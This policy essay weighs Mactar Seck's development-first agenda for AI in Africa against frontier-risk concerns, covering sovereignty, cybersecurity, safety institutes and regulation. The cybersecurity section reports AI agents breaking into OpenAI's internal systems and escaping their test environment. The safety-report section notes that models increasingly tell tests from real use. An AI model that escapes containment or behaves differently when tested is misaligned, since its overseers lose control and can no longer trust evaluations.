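If all these measures worked and every African were online by 2030, a farmer could ask an AI model about a diseased crop, and a clinic could use one to read scans. The gap in using AI would be much narrower, but the gap in building it might not be, because foreign companies would still own the leading models and most of the computers, and Africans would be paying them more as the number of users grew.

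A listener at the June 2025 session said that, on the internet as a whole, Africans were "not significant suppliers of anything", and he wanted more teaching of computer science. Seck agreed that supply was "where we have to go" and conceded that progress was still poor after some thirty years of talk about developing technology. He pointed to the Brazzaville centre and to two others, in Rwanda and Togo, that ECA had yet to set up.

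Data centres in Africa would help, but less than ECA's language of sovereignty implies. They would help local courts and regulators protect sensitive records, and would shorten delays. But they would run on imported chips and often on foreign software, and Keita warned that this dependence exposes African economies to shortages, price swings and suppliers they can't easily leave. Openly released AI models, which ECA wants to promote, would let African developers adapt a system without paying to train one from scratch, though they would still need computers to run it.

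Expanding connectivity still makes sense, because a data centre needs paying customers nearby and people who have never been online are unlikely to become AI researchers. But Seck's programme is much stronger on access than on production, and whether his 2030 date for digital sovereignty is realistic depends on what he meant by the term. If he meant that Africans would make their own chips and train leading models, 2030 is far too soon. When the interviewers pressed him, however, he talked about training, intellectual property and regulation. A government that can decide where its health records are stored, and on what terms a foreign company may use them, already has some sovereignty, even if the servers come from abroad.

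## Development first, or frontier risk first

Seck wanted Africans to have more AI, and sooner. People who work on frontier risk worry more about severe harm from the most capable systems, which could come from misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. The two concerns are compatible in principle, but governments have to decide which to focus on first.

### What Seck said about uses and rules

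In Riyadh, Seck put the uses of AI ahead of ethics and regulation, and he spent only a few sentences on the rules. According to the captions in IGF's *Digital Governance in Africa* (2024), he expected good governance of AI to "change the narrative" for Africa, and he included security among AI's uses.

Seck's main remark on regulation was that Africa needs "sound regulation, otherwise we will not promote innovation". Taken literally, this means that innovation depends on good rules. A hospital, for example, may not buy a diagnostic system if nobody knows who is liable for its mistakes. But the remark also sounds like a call for light rules, and Seck may have meant only that bad rules would put developers off.

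The *Global Africa* interview leans more clearly towards light rules. In it, Seck said ECA wanted to avoid "overly strict regulations" that could hold back new solutions in AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology, but he gave no example of such a regulation.

The dangers Seck did name were exclusion, dependence and cybercrime. He was most forceful about cybercrime, which he said could make all of Africa's digital investment useless. His estimate of its cost is doubtful, but he clearly saw it as more than a banking problem, since he linked it to terrorism and the stability of nations.

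In his known remarks, Seck neither discusses nor dismisses loss of control or catastrophic misuse of AI. Most of his recorded comments come from sessions on digital development, where nobody seems to have asked him about these risks. The fairest reading is therefore that his priority on development is a matter of emphasis.

### The seven risks

Seck's farewell lecture on 5 May 2026 was titled "From Opportunity to Risk: Are We Prepared for Africa's Technological Revolution?" He covered "seven major risks confronting Africa's technological future", according to ECA's *Farewell Lecture of Mactar Seck*. ECA's event page doesn't list the risks, and its only attachment is the agenda. Seck presumably names them in the video, which ECA posted without a transcript.

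ECA's description of the event suggests that most of the seven risks were about development. One stated aim was to identify risks that "could undermine Africa's technological progress", which are risks to the spread of technology and not necessarily dangers that come from it. ECA also calls the next decade an "existential crossroads" that will decide whether Africa leads, adapts or lags, whereas in writing on frontier risk "existential" usually refers to the survival of humanity. Cybersecurity could easily be one of the seven, though, and the description doesn't rule out loss of control.

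### The case for development first

The best argument for putting development first is that exclusion is already doing harm, while the worst frontier harms have not happened. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how exclusion reinforces itself. An estimated 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Few of them will become AI researchers, and many who do will move to countries with better pay and computers. Foreign companies then train the leading models on data in which Africans are poorly represented, and local firms lose customers to these companies, which leaves even less money for research at home.

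African governments also have more power over development than over frontier risk. They can build schools and power lines, but they have almost no say in how a Californian company trains its next model. It makes sense for officials with little time to spend it on problems they can do something about.

The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu took this argument much further than Seck, saying that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks electricity. Seck agreed that electricity came first but wanted countries to prepare for AI at the same time.

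### The case for frontier risk first

The opposing argument is that AI can harm countries that have no AI laboratories. A virus engineered with the help of AI would cross borders, and a hacker anywhere can attack a hospital in Nairobi. Countries with few doctors and small security teams would probably find it harder to recover. Governments also can't undo a pandemic, whereas they can still build a delayed school, although the delay harms the children who miss out.

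The main scientific source for this view is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second such report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. It found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing severe risks, but most such measures were voluntary.

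Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, is more outspoken when he speaks for himself. At a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026, he said serious danger arises when a system has a goal people did not intend, enough ability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act. If AI keeps improving and nobody learns how to give it the right goals, he thinks there will almost certainly be "AIs smart enough to go through our defenses" (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). This is one expert's prediction, though he is very well informed.

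The report doesn't rank frontier risk above development or recommend any policy. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. The governments of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated members of its advisory panel.

### An African agenda for safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), written by 25 researchers and practitioners, argues that Africans should not have to choose between development and frontier risk. It counts threats to rights, jobs and the environment as AI safety problems, alongside technical failures and existential risks. Many of its examples have already happened. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions. In Ghana, fraudsters have used deepfakes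 to impersonate people's relatives and steal mobile money.

In a global index, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any evidence of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, by the government or anyone else. Only Kenya had evidence in all three categories the index covered: government frameworks, government actions and the work of outside groups.

Their plan has five parts:

- an approach to policy based on human rights
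- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for fake content and mass manipulation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

The institute would test African models, study risks in the region and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models as well. Obtaining that power would be difficult, since Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The language tests would check only how well the warning system detects deepfakes and inflammatory stories in languages that companies monitor poorly, such as Kiswahili and Oromo.

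The warning system would monitor social media, messaging and radio, so a government could also use it to find critics. Segun and colleagues themselves report fears that the police in Uganda and the authorities in Zimbabwe could misuse facial recognition. Their emphasis on human rights would help only if someone independent ran the warning system.

The plan deals better with present harms than with frontier risk. One heading in the paper includes "loss of control", but the text below it covers private military contractors, terrorist propaganda and armed groups hijacking military systems. It doesn't discuss AI systems that act against their operators. The international report has since moved further from the African paper's agenda. Its 2025 edition, from which Segun and colleagues took their categories, covered bias, privacy and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to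 concentrate on frontier risk.

### Does one agenda take resources from the other?

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from African governments and the African Union (AU), along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the AU. They rated every strategy high on development. On safety, they rated the strategies of Nigeria and Morocco high and those of six countries low, including Senegal, Seck's home country.

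Nigeria's strategy shows that a government can be ambitious on paper about both development and frontier risk. But adding a chapter on safety to a strategy takes little effort, and Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that such documents often promise more than governments can deliver. They did not compare budgets or staff, where a trade-off would be easier to see.

They also give two arguments. The first, and stronger, is that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already affecting Africans, so governments can't put off all of AI safety until they are richer. This is convincing, but it has little bearing on loss of control. For longer-term dangers, including concentrated power and systems with the wrong goals, they argue that standards and contracts are hard to change once in place. That is a good reason to read a data-centre contract carefully, but a weaker one for a small ministry to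 hire someone to study how frontier models behave.

Officials do seem to face a trade-off in how they spend their time, since a week spent on biological weapons can't be spent on phone taxes. A shared institute would reduce the problem because one team could follow the research for 54 countries, though Segun and colleagues give no budget for the one they propose. Governments could also start with work that serves both aims, most obviously cybersecurity.

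### Weak defences and capable attackers

In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could outpace normal cyber defences within months. The alliance said in its advisory that AI makes attacks easier to carry out, faster and more complex, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

ECA published a similar warning on its website in October, five months after Seck's farewell. Russ, Cyra and Dembele write in *When the attacker is a machine* that a sophisticated attack used to take expertise, patience and often the backing of a state or a criminal group, but AI now lets people with modest skills find weaknesses and write attack code. The article carries a notice that the views are the authors' own.

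Their main example is a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which the company disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had relaxed some safety restrictions on its models to test their offensive abilities. A swarm of AI agents running on these models broke into OpenAI's internal systems and escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software. No human hacker directed the operation in real time.

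This case involves AI systems getting out of their developer's control, but it also involves cybersecurity, which was one of Seck's regular subjects. A government that took his warnings about cybercrime seriously would now have to prepare for attacks of this kind, whatever it thought about frontier risk in general.

African countries are plausibly more exposed than others, but the breach isn't evidence of this, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both technology companies with plenty of expertise. When an attack took weeks of skilled work, criminals had reason to choose rich targets. If an attack comes to take little work, a district hospital or a small bank is worth attacking too, and these organisations are the least likely to have a security team.

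Poor connectivity gives some protection against hacking because paper records can't be hacked. Seck's programme would gradually remove that protection by moving identity, payments and public services online. A single national database is convenient for citizens but also attractive to attackers. Speakers at a 2026 digital identity conference in Abidjan warned that AI-driven attacks and ransomware were increasing the risks to national identity systems in Africa and elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID systems now critical infrastructure requiring sovereign cyber defence* (2026).

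African governments have acted on this. Segun and colleagues count 39 African countries with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime and 36 with data protection laws, though they say the latter are often weakly enforced. In June 2026, ECA and the Ethiopian Cybersecurity Association held a conference on the subject in Addis Ababa, according to ECA's *Cybersecurity in the age of AI* (2026).

The numbers on actual attacks are less helpful. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, but with a count this high, most were probably automated probes that did no damage. Exposure is likely greater, but it is hard to say by how much.

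### Who gets the best defensive tools

Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic said its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities. A security team with such a model would have a large advantage over one without it.

African teams can't count on having access to a frontier model. After restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* considered what would follow if a US national security decision could cut off foreign users, and even allied institutions, overnight. Relying on a frontier AI company would then be a strategic vulnerability. African institutions would hardly be safer than US allies, so Seck's worry about dependence applies to defence as well as business.

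The two agendas conflict more directly over access to models than over budgets. Restricting a model that can break into computers keeps it from criminals, as people worried about frontier risk want, but also from a security team in Lomé. Releasing the model openly would help that team, and ECA wants to promote open models, but nobody can recall a model that an armed group has already downloaded.

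Digital Watch mentions "trusted access" as one of several options between full dependence and full sovereignty. This could mean that companies give vetted defenders, including African ones, access to their restricted models. An African safety institute could help vet them, which may be a better reason to create one than the hope of matching richer countries' testing. African governments would still need a promise that access would not end without notice.

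### Light rules, but for whom?

Seck did not say whom he wanted to protect from overly strict rules. Whether light regulation suits both aims depends mostly on whom he meant, because the risks differ greatly between a student in Dakar who builds an app for farmers, a company that trains one of the world's most capable models, and a ministry that runs an identity database.

Light rules make sense for the student. A 2023 Kenyan bill would require licenses for AI and robotics. Okolo and Raji report criticism that the bill's narrow approach and weak enforcement could hinder innovation. Licensing local developers would also do little about frontier risk, because they don't train frontier models. A Nigerian bill would require risk assessments but doesn't sort AI systems by how dangerous they are, so it could place similar duties on a crop app and a system that can write attack code.

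The case for strict duties is much stronger for frontier AI companies, and such duties would cost African start-ups little unless those companies passed on the expense or withdrew from the market. The AU's strategy, to which Seck contributed, already asks governments for "agile" rules on the safety of "advanced and complex AI Systems". Seck's general warning against strict rules is also too broad for biotechnology, where the companies' own tests could not rule out some risks.

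A single African government would struggle to enforce such duties on a foreign company. Leaving the job to Washington and Brussels, as supporters of development first might suggest, also has drawbacks. Safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African languages and conditions, according to research that Iluobe and Selvan cite, and Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. The yearly forum that Segun and colleagues propose seems more promising than 54 separate laws because it would let African states negotiate with AI companies together.

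Light rules are a mistake for a ministry that holds an identity database, whether development or frontier risk comes first. A serious breach would expose the people digital identity is meant to include, and might discourage others from registering. Several speakers in Abidjan wanted security built in from design and procurement onward. A ministry can write this requirement into a purchase contract without waiting for an AI law.
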